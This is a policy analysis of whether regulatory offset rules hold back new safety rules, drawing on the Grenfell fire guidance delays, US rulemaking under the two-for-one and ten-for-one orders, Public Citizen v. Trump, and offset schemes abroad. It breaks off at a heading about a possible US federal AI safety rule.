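The Housing Standards Review grew out of the Red Tape Challenge, part of the government's deregulation drive. It excluded safety standards and produced the department's largest recorded saving. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the review was largely responsible for the lack of progress on the coroner's recommendations between 2014 and 2015, because staff who were cutting other housing standards had less time for fire guidance. The offset rule made such savings valuable to the department, so it may also have contributed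 to the delay in this way, though the review had its own political backing.

The timetable limits how much of the delay the merger can explain. In March 2015, before anyone proposed the merger, officials already expected work on the fire review to continue throughout 2018. The September 2015 plan moved the end of the technical work to October 2019, a planned delay of less than a year. Even under the March timetable, the new technical edition would not have been ready by the time of the fire in June 2017. Officials' decision in 2013 to carry out a full review instead of quickly revising the pages on external walls probably mattered more. They chose the full review partly to please a deregulating department and partly because they believed the pages were clear enough.

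### Would an earlier review have dealt with the cladding?

Martin ordered seven studies for the review in 2012, on subjects that included sprinklers, basements and means of escape for disabled people. None dealt specifically with fire spreading over external walls or the dangers of combustible materials. Pickles assumed the research would cover external walls because the coroner had asked about them. The department received the studies in February 2015 but did not publish them until February 2019, because ministers took years to approve them and officials marked each request "routine".

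In 2014 Martin also commissioned the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, to study external fire spread. An article based on the study concluded that adequate guidance was already available. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the work had "no scientific or other value" and did not support this conclusion. If officials had finished the review on time and relied on the study, they might have left the external wall guidance much as it was.

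On the other hand, the industry had already identified the paragraph that needed attention. Paragraph 12.7 restricted combustible insulation and "filler material" in the walls of buildings over 18 metres high. Martin said he had meant "filler" to cover the plastic core of cladding panels, which would have ruled out panels like those at Grenfell. Several building professionals were surprised to hear this reading at a meeting of cladding specialists in July 2014, because the paragraph's heading mentioned only insulation.

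A short answer on the department's website could have settled the meaning. Sarah Colwell of BRE agreed to raise the idea with Martin and began a draft, then dropped it without telling him, and he forgot about it. Martin, Harral and Ledsome all told the Inquiry that the department could have published such an answer without particular difficulty, although lawyers and political advisers would have had to approve it. This was the quickest remedy, and it failed mainly through neglect. There is no sign that the offset rule played any part.

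It is also uncertain whether clearer guidance would have kept the panels off the tower. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation, including manipulated tests and misleading claims about fire performance. It did not identify any single cause of the disaster. The department's lawyer argued that competent professionals would not have approved the materials even under the existing guidance. Clearer guidance would have made such mistakes harder to excuse and easier for building inspectors to catch.

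The refurbishment finished in mid-2016, so a new edition published on the date Pickles gave the coroner might have come too late to change the choice of panels. A revision limited to external walls, published in 2013 or 2014, would have had a better chance. The failure to offer ministers that option therefore mattered more than any of the later delays.

### What changed after the fire

According to Ledsome, the government exempted fire safety regulations from the offset policy only after the fire. In June 2018 the business minister Andrew Griffiths (2018) announced the new Parliament's savings target and said that measures on the safety of people in buildings would not count against it if a department or regulator certified that they stemmed from, or related to, the government's response to Grenfell. Kelly Tolhurst (2019) confirmed in *Building Regulations*, a written answer to Parliament,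 that building regulations were excluded on that condition. Other safety rules, such as a costly new standard for machinery or vehicles, could still count against the target.

Griffiths also excluded measures with a net cost or saving of less than £5 million a year. This would have solved the problem of familiarisation cost, because a new edition like the one in the invented example would have been well below the threshold.

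New fire safety rules then moved quickly. The housing ministry consulted on Approved Document B from July to October 2018, according to MHCLG's *Building Safety Timeline*, and a ban on combustible materials in the external walls of many tall buildings took effect that December. Ministers followed it with a much larger reform of building safety. The UK government's *Draft Building Safety Bill Impact Assessment* estimated that the costs that could be valued would exceed the benefits that could be valued by £3.3 billion in present value. It classed the bill as "non qualifying", so the bill did not count towards the target, and Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022. A department that had to offset the costs of such a bill would have needed billions of pounds of cuts elsewhere.

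The speed of these changes does not show how much the offset rule had held them back, because the 72 deaths had also transformed the politics of fire safety. But ministers evidently thought the cost of new building safety rules should not have to be offset by savings elsewhere.

The government also began to publish the wider effects of significant measures alongside their cost to business. In its 2018 annual report, *Better Regulation*, it said that it wanted to avoid "a one-sided focus on the business impacts alone". However, the Regulatory Policy Committee complained in *Scope of the Better Regulation Framework* (2021) that exemptions let some measures with very significant effects on business escape both the target and the committee's own scrutiny. A safety rule can be exempt from offsets and still have its costs and benefits checked by an outside body.

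Parliament abolished the target in 2023, which left the exemption without a purpose (UK government, *Supplementary guidance note on the use of the previous Framework*, 2023). In its 2025 response to the Inquiry, the government said that the Building Safety Regulator would keep Approved Document B under continuous review. It also promised a public record of recommendations from public inquiries, to accompany the published reports of coroners. The housing department had not had a system for tracking coroners' recommendations, and Dawes, who took charge in March 2015, told the Inquiry that she had never heard of Lakanal House before the fire.

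## Is there wider evidence that offset rules stop new safety rules?

Agencies finished far fewer large rules in 2025 than in 2024. In fiscal 2025 the regulators of transport, workplace and product safety issued none that counted as regulatory actions under the ten-for-one order. This pattern could result from crowding out, in which agencies delay, weaken or abandon worthwhile new rules because of the offset requirement, or from a president's appointees opposing regulation anyway. The main studies do not separate the two causes, and the judge who looked most closely at delayed rules found that the 2017 order had not held them up.

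### What a fair test would need

Agencies publish repeals, so they are easy to count. An agency that drops an idea for a rule before proposing it publishes nothing, and a proposal can sit in the Unified Agenda for years without explanation. Counting repeals therefore misses the effect that matters most for safety, which is that new rules don't get made. The British fire safety review is a rare case where this effect is visible, because a public inquiry could read the officials' emails.

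Eighteen months into the 2017 order, Brookings described three possible outcomes: the order had stopped costly new rules altogether, agencies had added costly rules while diligently cutting old ones, or agencies had dodged the offsets. Its study examined the costly rules that agencies had issued and the repeals meant to offset them. That method can detect whether agencies made or dodged the offsets, but it gives only indirect evidence of whether the order stopped costly new rules.

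A fair test would compare similar agencies under the same president, only some of them subject to the offset rule. The 2017 order allows a partial test because it left out independent regulators such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which the 2025 order covers. A researcher could check whether rulemaking fell further in the executive departments than in the independent agencies after 2017, and whether the gap closed after 2025. This test would still be imperfect because the independent agencies had different leaders and came under closer White House control in 2025 for other reasons.

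The alternative is to track individual rules, which requires evidence that an agency meant to issue a rule, lacked the offsets, and would have issued it if it had them.

### The fall in new US rules

The Federal Register shrank 43 percent, from 107,262 pages in 2024 to 61,584 in 2025, according to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center. Page counts are a crude measure of new rules because agencies also publish repeals there. The center's count of economically significant final rules, broadly those with an effect of $100 million or more a year, fell from 129 to 43 over the same period.

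The drop looks larger than it should because agencies hurry to finish rules before a president leaves office, as they did in 2024. The center therefore also compares presidents' first years:

| First year | Economically significant final rules | Offset order |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2009 | 54 | None |
| Trump, 2017 | 23 | Two-for-one |
| Biden, 2021 | 70 | None |
| Trump, 2025 | 43 | Ten-for-one |

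The two lowest totals came in the two years with an offset order, but President Trump was in office in both, so these figures can't separate the order's effect from the president's. The size of the ratio doesn't seem to have mattered much. Agencies finished almost twice as many of these rules under ten-for-one as under two-for-one, although the totals include large repeals as well as new requirements.

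Several other things held back new rules in early 2025. On 20 January, 11 days before he signed the offset order, President Trump told agencies to hold new rules until his appointees had reviewed them, as new presidents usually do. EPA then delayed four rules it had published in the last weeks of 2024, and OIRA lists that delay as a deregulatory action. Congress overturned 22 Biden rules. Government Executive reported that Katie Tracy of Public Citizen also blamed agencies' weaker ability to regulate on the departure of hundreds of thousands of federal employees and on the requirement that independent regulators send their proposed rules to the White House. An agency with fewer staff and reluctant leaders would write fewer safety rules even without an offset requirement.

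The total number of rules has since recovered somewhat. Leahey (2026) reports in *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* that there were 281 final rules in August 2026, up from 218 a year earlier, and 143 proposals, up from 136. The number flagged as significant fell from 35 to 31. These monthly figures also mix repeals with new requirements, so they don't show whether agencies have gone back to writing protective rules.

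Agencies also kept starting new rulemakings under the two-for-one order. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2025) counted more than 400 active rulemakings that first appeared in the Agenda in the last year of President Trump's first term, compared with 275 in the fall 2024 edition, when no offset order was in force. Many of the 400 were probably repeals, but the count does not suggest that agencies gave up on rulemaking.

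### The five regulatory actions of fiscal 2025

Under the ten-for-one order, OIRA counted five regulatory actions in fiscal 2025: two at Health and Human Services and one each at EPA, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). EPA identifies its own in the published rule. The titles on OIRA's list suggest what the others were:

| Agency | Rule | What it does | Likely reason it passed |
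|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Delaware River water standards | Sets minimum oxygen levels for fish | A consent decree required it |
| FCC | Security of test laboratories (probable) | Stops laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries from certifying electronics | National security |
| NRC | Fee schedule for 2025 (probable) | Charges reactor operators and others for the commission's work | Congress requires the commission to recover its costs each year |
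| Health and Human Services | Two Medicare rules (probable) | Set payments or plan terms for the coming year | Medicare needs new rates and terms each year |

The EPA rule covers 38 miles of river between Philadelphia and Wilmington. It sets the oxygen levels that young sturgeon and other fish need, so sewage works will probably have to remove more ammonia. EPA proposed the standards in December 2023. The Delaware Riverkeeper Network sued in October 2024 because the agency had missed a 90-day deadline in the Clean Water Act (Water Online, 2025). Wastewater utilities urged EPA to withdraw the standards and the consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, according to Inside EPA's *EPA finalizes Biden-era Delaware River plan as proposed* (2025). EPA finalized the rule almost unchanged.

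The rule passed because EPA had a legal duty to finish it, not because its benefits were unusually large. EPA (2025) estimated costs of $185.6 million a year and benefits of $134.3 million at a 7 percent discount rate. At a 3 percent rate, the benefits exceeded the costs by $11.9 million. These figures leave out some benefits that EPA could not put a dollar value on, such as protecting endangered sturgeon. Safety rules with much larger net benefits made no progress that year.

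The FCC rule comes closest to a technical safety rule, because it covers laboratories that test devices before they go on sale, but it is about who controls those laboratories. The order's exemption for national security probably didn't apply, because the FCC had put the rule through the usual public comment process. The NRC's fees do not change how anyone builds or runs a reactor. The two rules at Health and Human Services are the hardest to identify. The department listed five Medicare rules for the coming year, and little else on its list looks like a costly new requirement.

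None of the five appears to set a standard for building, testing or maintaining something so that it does not injure people. EPA states that its rule does not concern human health. Agencies issued most of the five to meet a deadline or as part of a yearly cycle. An offset rule would produce this pattern, because a legal deadline lets an agency postpone the offsets. But appointees who disliked regulation would also produce it, by issuing the rules the law required and dropping the rest.

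The center's 43 large rules include so few regulatory actions mainly because the two counts define rules differently. A rule is economically significant if it has a large effect in either direction, so the 43 include big repeals, some of which removed protections. They also include rules that mostly move money, such as changes to Medicare payments. OIRA's count of five includes only rules that add costs and are not exempt, and it stops at the end of September. In American Action Forum's tally for calendar 2025, exempt rules outnumbered regulatory ones. Neither the 43 nor the five is therefore a count of safety rules, and the five leave out any safety rule that was minor, exempt or labelled deregulatory.

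### Did agencies run out of offsets?

Agencies issued five regulatory actions in fiscal 2025, although their 646 removals would have been enough for 64. The number of removals therefore did not limit new rules across the government.

A shortage of savings was a more plausible limit at the agencies that regulate safety. The Department of Transportation's savings were equivalent to only about $1.6 million a year, so one modest vehicle standard would have used them up. The Department of Labor and the Consumer Product Safety Commission had no measurable savings. All three finished the year without a regulatory action.

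This is suggestive, but the causation could run the other way. An agency that plans no costly rules has little reason to look for savings. Labor's list fits that explanation. Fifteen of its 26 removals came from the office that oversees federal contractors' employment practices. Only two came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards. One concerned an advisory committee on construction safety, and the other cancelled guidance on restroom access for transgender workers. If OSHA had been trying to make room for an expensive safety standard, it would probably have looked for larger savings.

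### Public Citizen v. Trump

The most direct attempt to prove crowding out was a lawsuit against the two-for-one order. Public Citizen, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Communications Workers of America union sued the president and the heads of 13 agencies in February 2017. Before a court could decide whether the order was legal, the plaintiffs had to show that it had injured, or would injure, at least one of their members. To do that, they had to show that an agency had intended to issue a particular rule and that the order had delayed it.

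The plaintiffs named more than a dozen rules. In an early motion, Public Citizen relied on two Department of Transportation rules: one on disclosing airline baggage fees, which the department had withdrawn, and one on car safety, which had stalled. Midpage, a legal research service, also mentions an OSHA workplace rule in its summary. By the end of the case, the plaintiffs relied on the car safety rule and an energy-efficiency standard for commercial water heaters.

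The car rule was their best example. In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed requiring all new cars and light trucks to carry radios that exchange information and warn drivers of an impending crash, a technology called vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V). NHTSA expected it to prevent more than 1,000 deaths a year once fully adopted, and to cost at least $2 billion a year for the first several years. The car industry generally supported a mandate because the radios are of little use unless other cars have compatible ones.

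After the change of president, the Department of Transportation said it was revising many rule schedules so that its new leaders could review them. A month later it said instead that it was evaluating rules under the two-for-one order, and it published similar notices for five more months. By spring 2017 the department had moved the V2V rule to the Agenda's list of long-term actions, with no date for the next step.

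Judge Randolph Moss dismissed the case in 2018 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the delay put any member at substantially greater risk. The plaintiffs then claimed a different injury, that two members of Public Citizen wanted to buy cars with V2V and could not. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, February 2019), Moss accepted that the order had plausibly delayed the rule. At the rate the department was cutting costs, it would have needed almost seven decades to offset the rule's cost. NHTSA had never expressed doubts about the proposal. Moss inferred that officials might not hurry to finish a rule they would not be allowed to issue.

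A plausible claim kept the case alive but was not enough to win it. Moss let the plaintiffs send written questions to the government, and the answers decided the matter. A transportation official stated under penalty of perjury that the order "has not been a factor affecting any" decision about when or whether to issue the V2V rule. The department said it was still weighing the technical merits. Other radio technologies had emerged since the proposal, and it had asked for public comment on them in December 2018. It also admitted that it had not identified any rules to repeal to offset the V2V rule and had not asked for a waiver.

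The Department of Energy gave a similar sworn answer about water heaters. It blamed a petition from the gas industry and disputes over its economic model. The two-for-one order was also a weak explanation here, because Congress's deadline had already passed and agencies could issue rules with such deadlines before finding offsets.

Moss dismissed the suit in December 2019 in another opinion titled *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump* (2019). He had "little doubt" that the V2V delay so far was unrelated to the order. He also rejected the argument that the order was bound to delay the rule later. He reasoned that nobody could predict when NHTSA would finish its review, what the rule would then cost, or how much the department would have saved by then. He later dismissed a similar suit by three states, *State of California v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

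Despite his ruling, Moss wrote that it was "certainly plausible, and perhaps likely" that the order had delayed or derailed some new rules. He gave three reasons why nobody could say which ones. The government had no procedure for telling the public when the order held up a rule. Agencies seldom record why they let an optional rule stall. And the order was part of a general wariness of regulation that could have caused the same delays.

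The sworn denials are good evidence because officials who falsely denied that the order had influenced them would have risked prosecution. But the evidence is limited. The plaintiffs got only written answers prepared for a lawsuit, whereas the Grenfell Tower Inquiry could read internal emails. An official could also truthfully say that the order had not affected any decision if the rule had never come up for a decision.

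Later events support the department's account of the V2V rule. By September 2020 the department had reported savings of about $100 billion, enough to cover a rule costing $7 billion a year indefinitely. It still did not issue the V2V rule, but it had only a few months left to do so. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021, and NHTSA withdrew the proposal in 2023. By then the FCC had reassigned much of the radio band the rule depended on. The lack of offsets might have stopped the rule in 2018 if it had been ready, but it was not the only obstacle and probably not the main one.

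### Safety rules withdrawn in 2025

The safety proposals that agencies abandoned under the ten-for-one order raise the same difficulty. OIRA's list of removals for fiscal 2025 includes a proposal on novelty motorcycle helmets, which look like protective helmets but do not meet the federal standard. It also includes the proposals for speed limiters on heavy trucks and a salmonella framework for raw poultry.

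The two transport proposals had stalled long before 2025. NHTSA proposed the helmet rule in 2015, and two agencies at the Department of Transportation proposed the speed limiter rule in 2016. Both were still unfinished when President Biden left office after four years without an offset order. Truck speed limits were controversial among drivers and hauliers, which is a simpler explanation for the delay. The credit for a removal may have encouraged the department to withdraw the proposals formally, but it cannot explain the decade of delay before that.

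The timing of the salmonella framework fits crowding out better. The Department of Agriculture proposed it in 2024 and withdrew it in the first months of the new order. But the department's leadership changed at the same time, and the poultry industry had opposed the proposal. Showing that offsets mattered would require a document in which officials said they wanted to keep the framework but could not find the savings to offset it.

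The evidence on workplace and product safety is weaker still. The plaintiffs in the 2017 suit named a workplace rule but ultimately did not rely on it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's count for fiscal 2025 could be zero because it dropped rules for lack of offsets, had no rules ready, or had leaders who did not want any.

### What critics and defenders have measured

Defenders of the orders readily say that the orders hold back new rules. American Action Forum writes that the regulatory budget "largely constrained new costs" in 2025. Dan Goldbeck, its director of regulatory policy, told Government Executive that the slower pace of new rules was perhaps more significant than the repeals, because it gives industry a better idea of what to expect. *Trump 2.0*, a chapter in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's 2026 survey of federal regulation, describes "an effective freeze on most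 major new regulatory undertakings". It also argues that government intervention has not shrunk overall, because much of it has moved into tariffs, conditional subsidies and stakes in private companies, which are not included in counts of rules.

Critics agree about the slowdown but consider it harmful. Neither side's evidence says much about the offset rule in particular:

| Source | Evidence | How well it isolates the offset rule |
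|---|---|---|
| George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center | Large rules in presidents' first years | Poorly: the president and the order change together |
| American Action Forum | Costs of rules published in 2025 | Poorly: no comparison with agencies outside the order |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Rule and page counts | Not at all: it credits several executive actions together |
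| Brookings | Costly rules issued under the 2017 order, and their offsets | Poorly: it cannot count rules that agencies never proposed |
| Public Citizen v. Trump | Sworn answers about two delayed rules | Fairly well for those two rules, but the answers came from the defendants |

Of these, only the lawsuit dealt directly with why a particular rule was late. It was awkward for the government, because the White House had boasted in briefings on the two-for-one order about how many regulatory actions agencies had delayed or made inactive. In court, government departments denied that the order had delayed either rule. Both claims could be true if the White House total included rules that its appointees would have shelved without the order.

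## Can an offset rule be designed to spare safety rules?

Canada has come closest to an offset rule that does not hinder safety rules, because its officials count only the cost of paperwork. They can require expensive safety equipment without finding matching savings, but for the same reason the rule does little to limit what regulation costs. Other governments have listed safety as exempt, ignored one-off costs or let a committee grant exceptions. None of the evaluations of these schemes measured whether ministries delayed or dropped safety rules, so the evidence for each design is mostly about which costs officials count and how they have used the exceptions.

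### Canada's paperwork rule

In the preamble of the *Red Tape Reduction Act* (2015), Canada's Parliament wrote that the one-for-one rule must not harm people's health or safety, or the country's economy. When a regulation adds administrative burden to business, the government must cut an equal amount elsewhere. If the regulation is new rather than an amendment, the government must also repeal an existing regulation. Each minister's departments have 24 months to find the offsets among their own rules, and they can count cuts they made earlier.

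James van Raalte, an official at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which runs the rule, told MPs that submitting reports and preparing for inspections count under it. He said that meeting the requirements that protect people, such as testing each batch of a product, does not count (Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates, *Evidence*, 2020).

A school bus rule shows how much this leaves out. In the year to March 2025, the government required all new school buses to carry equipment that lets the driver see around the outside of the bus. Officials expect the rule to prevent 6 deaths and 152 injuries over ten years, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Annual Report for the 2024 to 2025 Fiscal Year*. Bus makers have to buy the equipment, but the government did not have to offset that cost. Across all regulations that year, departments added C$1.8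 million a year in paperwork costs, while 21 of the largest regulations had total costs of C$50.4 billion in present value. Officials calculate the two figures differently, but on a common basis the paperwork would still be well under 1 percent of those total costs.

A safety rule can even count as a saving under an offset rule. In 2023 Transport Canada proposed changes to its rules on carrying dangerous goods that would cost more than the benefits it could value in dollars. It justified them partly by safety benefits it could not value this way. Because the changes slightly reduced paperwork, the department recorded a saving of $347 a year (Canada Gazette, 2023). The proposed *Transportation of Dangerous Goods by Rail Security Regulations* (Canada Gazette, 2017) needed only $2,226 a year in offsets and the repeal of one regulation.

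This protection is weaker for safety rules that work through paperwork, such as a duty to report accidents or to prove that a product is safe before selling it. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the internal review of the Red Tape Reduction Act*, Canadian regulators said that outcome-based rules, which set a result and let firms choose the method, can also add administrative burden, and they asked for new exemptions. A Canadian regulator that wants to avoid offsets therefore has a reason to specify the equipment instead of asking firms to show that they have controlled the danger.

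The internal review covers April 2012 to March 2021, when departments removed $83.6 million a year of paperwork costs and added $23.1 million, a net cut of $60.5 million. By March 2025 the net cut had reached $91.6 million a year. Departments also repealed 248 regulations and added 63 that counted, but 87 percent of the repealed ones had put no paperwork on business. The reviewers found that officials usually applied the rule once they had cost estimates, too late to have much influence on a regulation's design. That is weak evidence against crowding out, since a rule applied so late is unlikely to make officials abandon an idea early.

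Business groups want a tighter rule. Planincic, Klopp and Holden (2026), in *From Barriers to Breakthroughs*, a report for the Business Council of Alberta, estimate that the rule reaches only about a fifth of federal regulations. Two changes to customs forms accounted for 99.77 percent of the paperwork cuts in 2023-24, which left room for paperwork to grow in other sectors. The report recommends requiring net reductions and later moving towards managing total compliance cost, which would include the cost of equipment on school buses.

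The Act also limits the consequences when a department cannot find its offsets. Failing to comply with the rule does not by itself invalidate a regulation, and nobody can sue the government over it. By March 2021 three portfolios had missed the deadline for offsetting paperwork costs: Transport, Environment and Fisheries. Transport and Environment caught up within two weeks each time, but Fisheries still had not. All three regulate safety or the environment, so the rule may be hardest to meet for departments that keep having to respond to new hazards. The Secretariat warned that compliance could become harder over time, and that departments would no longer be able to comply once they had used up their banked savings and could cut nothing more "without compromising health, safety, security or the environment".

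### Germany, the EU and the US states

Germany counts more of a rule's cost. As Renda described the scheme in 2022, ministries must offset any increase in recurring compliance costs for business, usually within a year. These costs include yearly inspections and maintenance as well as paperwork, but not one-off costs. A German rule that made firms fit guards to their machines would need offsets for the cost of servicing the guards but not for the cost of buying them.

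The German government's offset rule also exempts exact copies of EU law, measures against substantial security threats, and rules whose effects last no more than a year. The offset rule must not obstruct or delay the coalition parties' agreed programme. The government reported net relief to business of about €3.5 billion between 2015 and 2021. EU laws outside the scheme added costs of about €0.5 billion a year. One-off costs reached €5.8 billion in a single reporting year, largely because of measures against Covid-19.

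Like Canada, the European Commission offsets only administrative costs. Its officials estimate other compliance costs in impact assessments where feasible. The Commission normally looks for an offset in the same policy area, but it can take one from another area, report it the following year or exempt the proposal. Parliament and the Council can add costs when they amend a proposal, after the Commission has calculated its costs. When Renda wrote, the scheme had no results to evaluate.

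Broughel finds that US states' caps on the number of rules or requirements limit the volume of regulation better than the 2017 federal order did, partly because they cover nearly all existing rules and not only new ones. He does not claim that they are better for safety. A cap on requirements counts a required form the same as a required guardrail, and a detailed technical standard uses up far more of the allowance than a short instruction.

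| Scheme | What officials count | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Cost of paperwork, and the number of new regulations | Equipment, training and testing |
| Germany | Recurring compliance cost to business | One-off costs and exact copies of EU law |
| European Union | Administrative cost | Other compliance costs |
| South Korea | Direct cost to business and individuals | Rules on safety, public order, financial stability and other listed subjects |
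| Mexico | Compliance cost, and the number of obligations | Emergency rules, rules with an end date or a planned evaluation, and presidential rules |
| Most US states with caps | Number of rules or requirements | How much each one costs |

### A standing exemption for safety

South Korea's scheme exempts regulations "directly related to maintenance of order, public life, or safety". Such an exemption protects safety rules whatever they cost, even when officials are too timid to ask for special treatment, as British officials were over fire guidance before the Grenfell Tower fire.

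The difficulty is deciding which rules count as safety rules. About 72 percent of the new rules in the Korean pilot were exempt, but the exemptions also covered treaties, fees, penalties and fair competition, so safety rules made up only part of that share. An agency could also avoid offsetting a costly labelling or licensing requirement by putting it in a safety rule.

Canada has a similar exemption, but ministers on the Treasury Board must approve each use. It covers emergencies and "unique or exceptional circumstances", including cases where the one-for-one rule would compromise public health or safety. Ministers used it, for example, for a temporary ban on importing salamanders that might carry a fungal disease. By March 2021 they had exempted 124 of the 212 regulations that added paperwork for business, including 69 on these grounds. Eight of the 14 exempt regulations with large costs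 were part of the response to Covid-19. In 2024-25, however, ministers exempted seven regulations, none of them on these grounds. Departments evidently did not start using the safety clause routinely to avoid the rule, though they also have less reason to try because the scheme counts so little cost.

### A waiver with a named decision-maker and a deadline

A waiver is useful for a rule that nobody foresaw when writing the exemptions. In Germany, a ministry that cannot find an offset can ask a committee of state secretaries, the senior officials of every ministry, for an exemption. The National Regulatory Control Council, an independent body that checks cost estimates, must also approve the exemption. The committee can also cap the offset if the new cost clearly exceeds what the ministry could save.

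No German ministry had asked for an exemption by 2022. Ministries may have found enough savings, since the scheme was well in surplus. They might also have avoided asking because it meant admitting failure to every other ministry and to an outside watchdog. British officials' failure to seek a waiver for fire safety shows that a lack of requests doesn't prove that nobody needed an exemption.

A deadline for deciding exemption requests would help, because an unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal. The Canadian and German deadlines apply to finding the offsets, not to answering exemption requests. An offset rule could also require each request to state the expected deaths and injuries, so that anyone refusing it would be aware of them.

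Canada's Parliament drafted a stricter kind of waiver in March 2026, though for the opposite purpose. The amended Act lets a minister exempt a firm from existing rules so that it can test a product or process in clean technology or financial technology. The minister must conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks, consult for at least 30 days and get approval from the President of the Treasury Board. The exemption lasts up to three years and can be extended to a total of six. Ministers cannot use it to set aside certain Acts, including the Nuclear Safety and Control Act.

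A safety waiver could copy the named minister, the written test and the consultation, but should not copy the rule that ministers may generally ignore a request. The risk of abuse comes from influence, since a named official can favour the rules of a powerful minister or industry. In the American scheme, the president's chief of staff can obtain an exemption without giving a reason.

### Pooling offsets across government

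Pooling lets one department's savings cover another's new rule. This matters most to a regulator with a new subject, which has few old rules to cut. Health Canada had to write rules for vaping and legal cannabis after the one-for-one law passed, and still cut $4.2 million of paperwork costs and 13 regulations. It could do this because it had more than 130 regulations, on subjects from toys to medicines, whereas a small regulator would have struggled to find enough to cut.

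In Mexico, a regulator that proves its sector has no existing rules to remove can ask the national regulatory commission to waive the offset requirement. In Germany, a ministry can ask other ministries to supply the offset.

Schemes that require offsets to come from the same policy area can put existing protections at risk, because a safety regulator then has mostly safety rules to cut. For example, Mexico's government reported almost $15.8 billion in savings between March 2017 and October 2019, and about $12.7 billion came from a single change that gave banks more freedom in how they used their capital. Officials repealed at least four existing provisions as part of the offset requirement. Limits on the use of capital exist partly to protect depositors and other banks from a bank failure, and the savings figure does not subtract any loss of that protection.

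When departments pool their savings, one large cut can offset years of new rules, so the cap stops limiting anyone. The cut to Canadian customs forms did this on a small scale. Pooling also lets a department with political backing take savings that a safety regulator needed.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Forward Regulatory Plan* (2026) would let departments bank another government's paperwork cuts as offsets, for example from a change to an American regulation, if the cuts resulted from cooperation with the Canadian regulator. This would give safety regulators offsets that remove no Canadian protection. But it would be hard to check whether the cooperation caused the foreign change, and a department could claim credit for a change that would have happened anyway. The plan would also let the Treasury Board exempt rules that arise from formal cooperation, and it commits the Secretariat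 to review the Act.

### Counting benefits as well as costs

If officials subtracted benefits from costs, the smoke-alarm rule described earlier, with £40 million of benefits and £10 million of costs, would count as a gain of £30 million. It would need no offset and could offset the cost of another rule. But the same would be true of every rule that passes a cost-benefit test, so the offset requirement would repeat a test that many governments already have. A supporter like Broughel would reject this design because he thinks a good regulatory budget should admit only rules that save costs.

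Benefits are also easier to inflate than costs, because they often rest on a forecast of how many accidents a rule will prevent. Understating them is as much of a problem for safety. In 2024-25, ten of Canada's 29 costliest regulations had higher monetised costs than monetised benefits, which the Secretariat attributes mainly to benefits that officials could not put a money value on. If an account included only monetised benefits, those ten would have appeared as net losses.

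Under a more modest version, agencies weigh benefits only when they repeal a rule. South Korean agencies must do a cost-benefit analysis of any regulation they cut as an offset. Renda recommends a full impact assessment of such repeals, so that governments don't remove large benefits along with the costs. This protects existing safety rules without letting every new rule through. But analyzing each offset takes time, so a regulator short of staff may find it harder to issue a new rule.

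### Independent checks

An outside body can stop departments from inventing savings, as Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee did with pensions. Canada relies on departments' own estimates, made with a standard calculator. Businesses told the reviewers that the estimates did not reflect their real costs. Departments are supposed to test their estimates with the affected firms, but the reviewers suggested that they often did not.

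Checking cost estimates does not in itself spare safety rules. Departments tend to understate the cost of new rules and overstate the savings from removing old ones, so a strict checking body usually makes offsets harder to find. The check helps a safety regulator only if the body also examines what people lose when a rule is removed. Checking does not settle every argument, and German industry groups still dispute the official figures despite the council's work.

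The most useful German practice is that the council publishes one-off costs even though they need no offset. Readers can see the €5.8 billion, and ministries can still require firms to buy safety equipment without finding savings to offset it. A government that exempted safety rules could publish their costs too, which would make it harder to pass off an ordinary burden as a safety rule.

### Do exemptions defeat the purpose?

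Renda concludes that a carefully designed offset rule is compatible with an ambitious policy agenda. His main example is Germany, which pursued its energy transition, a large programme to replace nuclear and fossil power, while its offset rule was in force. He also concludes that offset rules achieved little where governments allowed many exceptions or counted too little, as in Canada, Mexico and Britain.

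Germany excluded one-off costs and EU law from its offset rule and told officials not to delay the coalition's programme. Those exclusions probably explain much of why the rule did not obstruct ambitious policies. Germany's example therefore shows that a cabinet can protect policies it has already chosen. It gives less reason to expect protection for a safety rule that no party has promised, such as a revision of technical guidance, the kind of measure that stalled in Britain.

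Exemptions weaken offset rules less than they appear to. Only 13.7 percent of new federal proposals in Mexico came under the offset rule between 2017 and 2019, but the rest include proposals that imposed no compliance costs and so had nothing to offset. Canadian businesses told the reviewers that exemptions weakened the one-for-one rule, and complained most about the tax exemption, but 110 of the 124 exempt regulations had low costs. The Canadian rule's definition of what counts kept far more regulatory costs out of the account than the exemptions did.

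Exempting safety rules would defeat the purpose of an offset rule meant to limit total cost, because safety rules can be among the most expensive. Renda considers it more realistic to use offset rules to make officials look for costs that bring no benefit, and a safety exemption would not prevent that. For example, fitting a guard to a machine has a benefit, but filling in a second form to record the same guard might not.

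### Writing the ratio into US law

Some members of Congress want a much stricter design, with bills that would write a ratio of three-for-one or ten-for-one into law. A statutory limit used to have support from both parties. In 2010 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, proposed that agencies offset the cost of new rules by cutting the cost of old ones. Broughel notes that most such bills in recent years have come from Republicans.

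A statute would last longer than an executive order, because a president cannot revoke an Act of Congress, but its exemptions would also be harder to change. The budget director could exempt a safety rule only if Congress had granted that power, so the protection of safety rules would depend on the statute's wording.

Courts would also matter more if the requirement were law and not just a White House memorandum, because a manufacturer could argue that an agency had issued a safety rule illegally without its ten removals. Canada's law prevents that argument by stating that a missing offset does not invalidate a regulation. If Congress left out a similar clause, opponents of a safety rule could challenge each of the ten repeals as well as the rule itself, and an agency might have to win every case to keep the rule in force.

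A statutory ratio could also conflict with older laws that require agencies to issue safety standards. Congress would have to state which law prevails, or leave judges to decide whether an agency without offsets must still meet a deadline for a standard.

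## Could a US federal AI safety rule get through?

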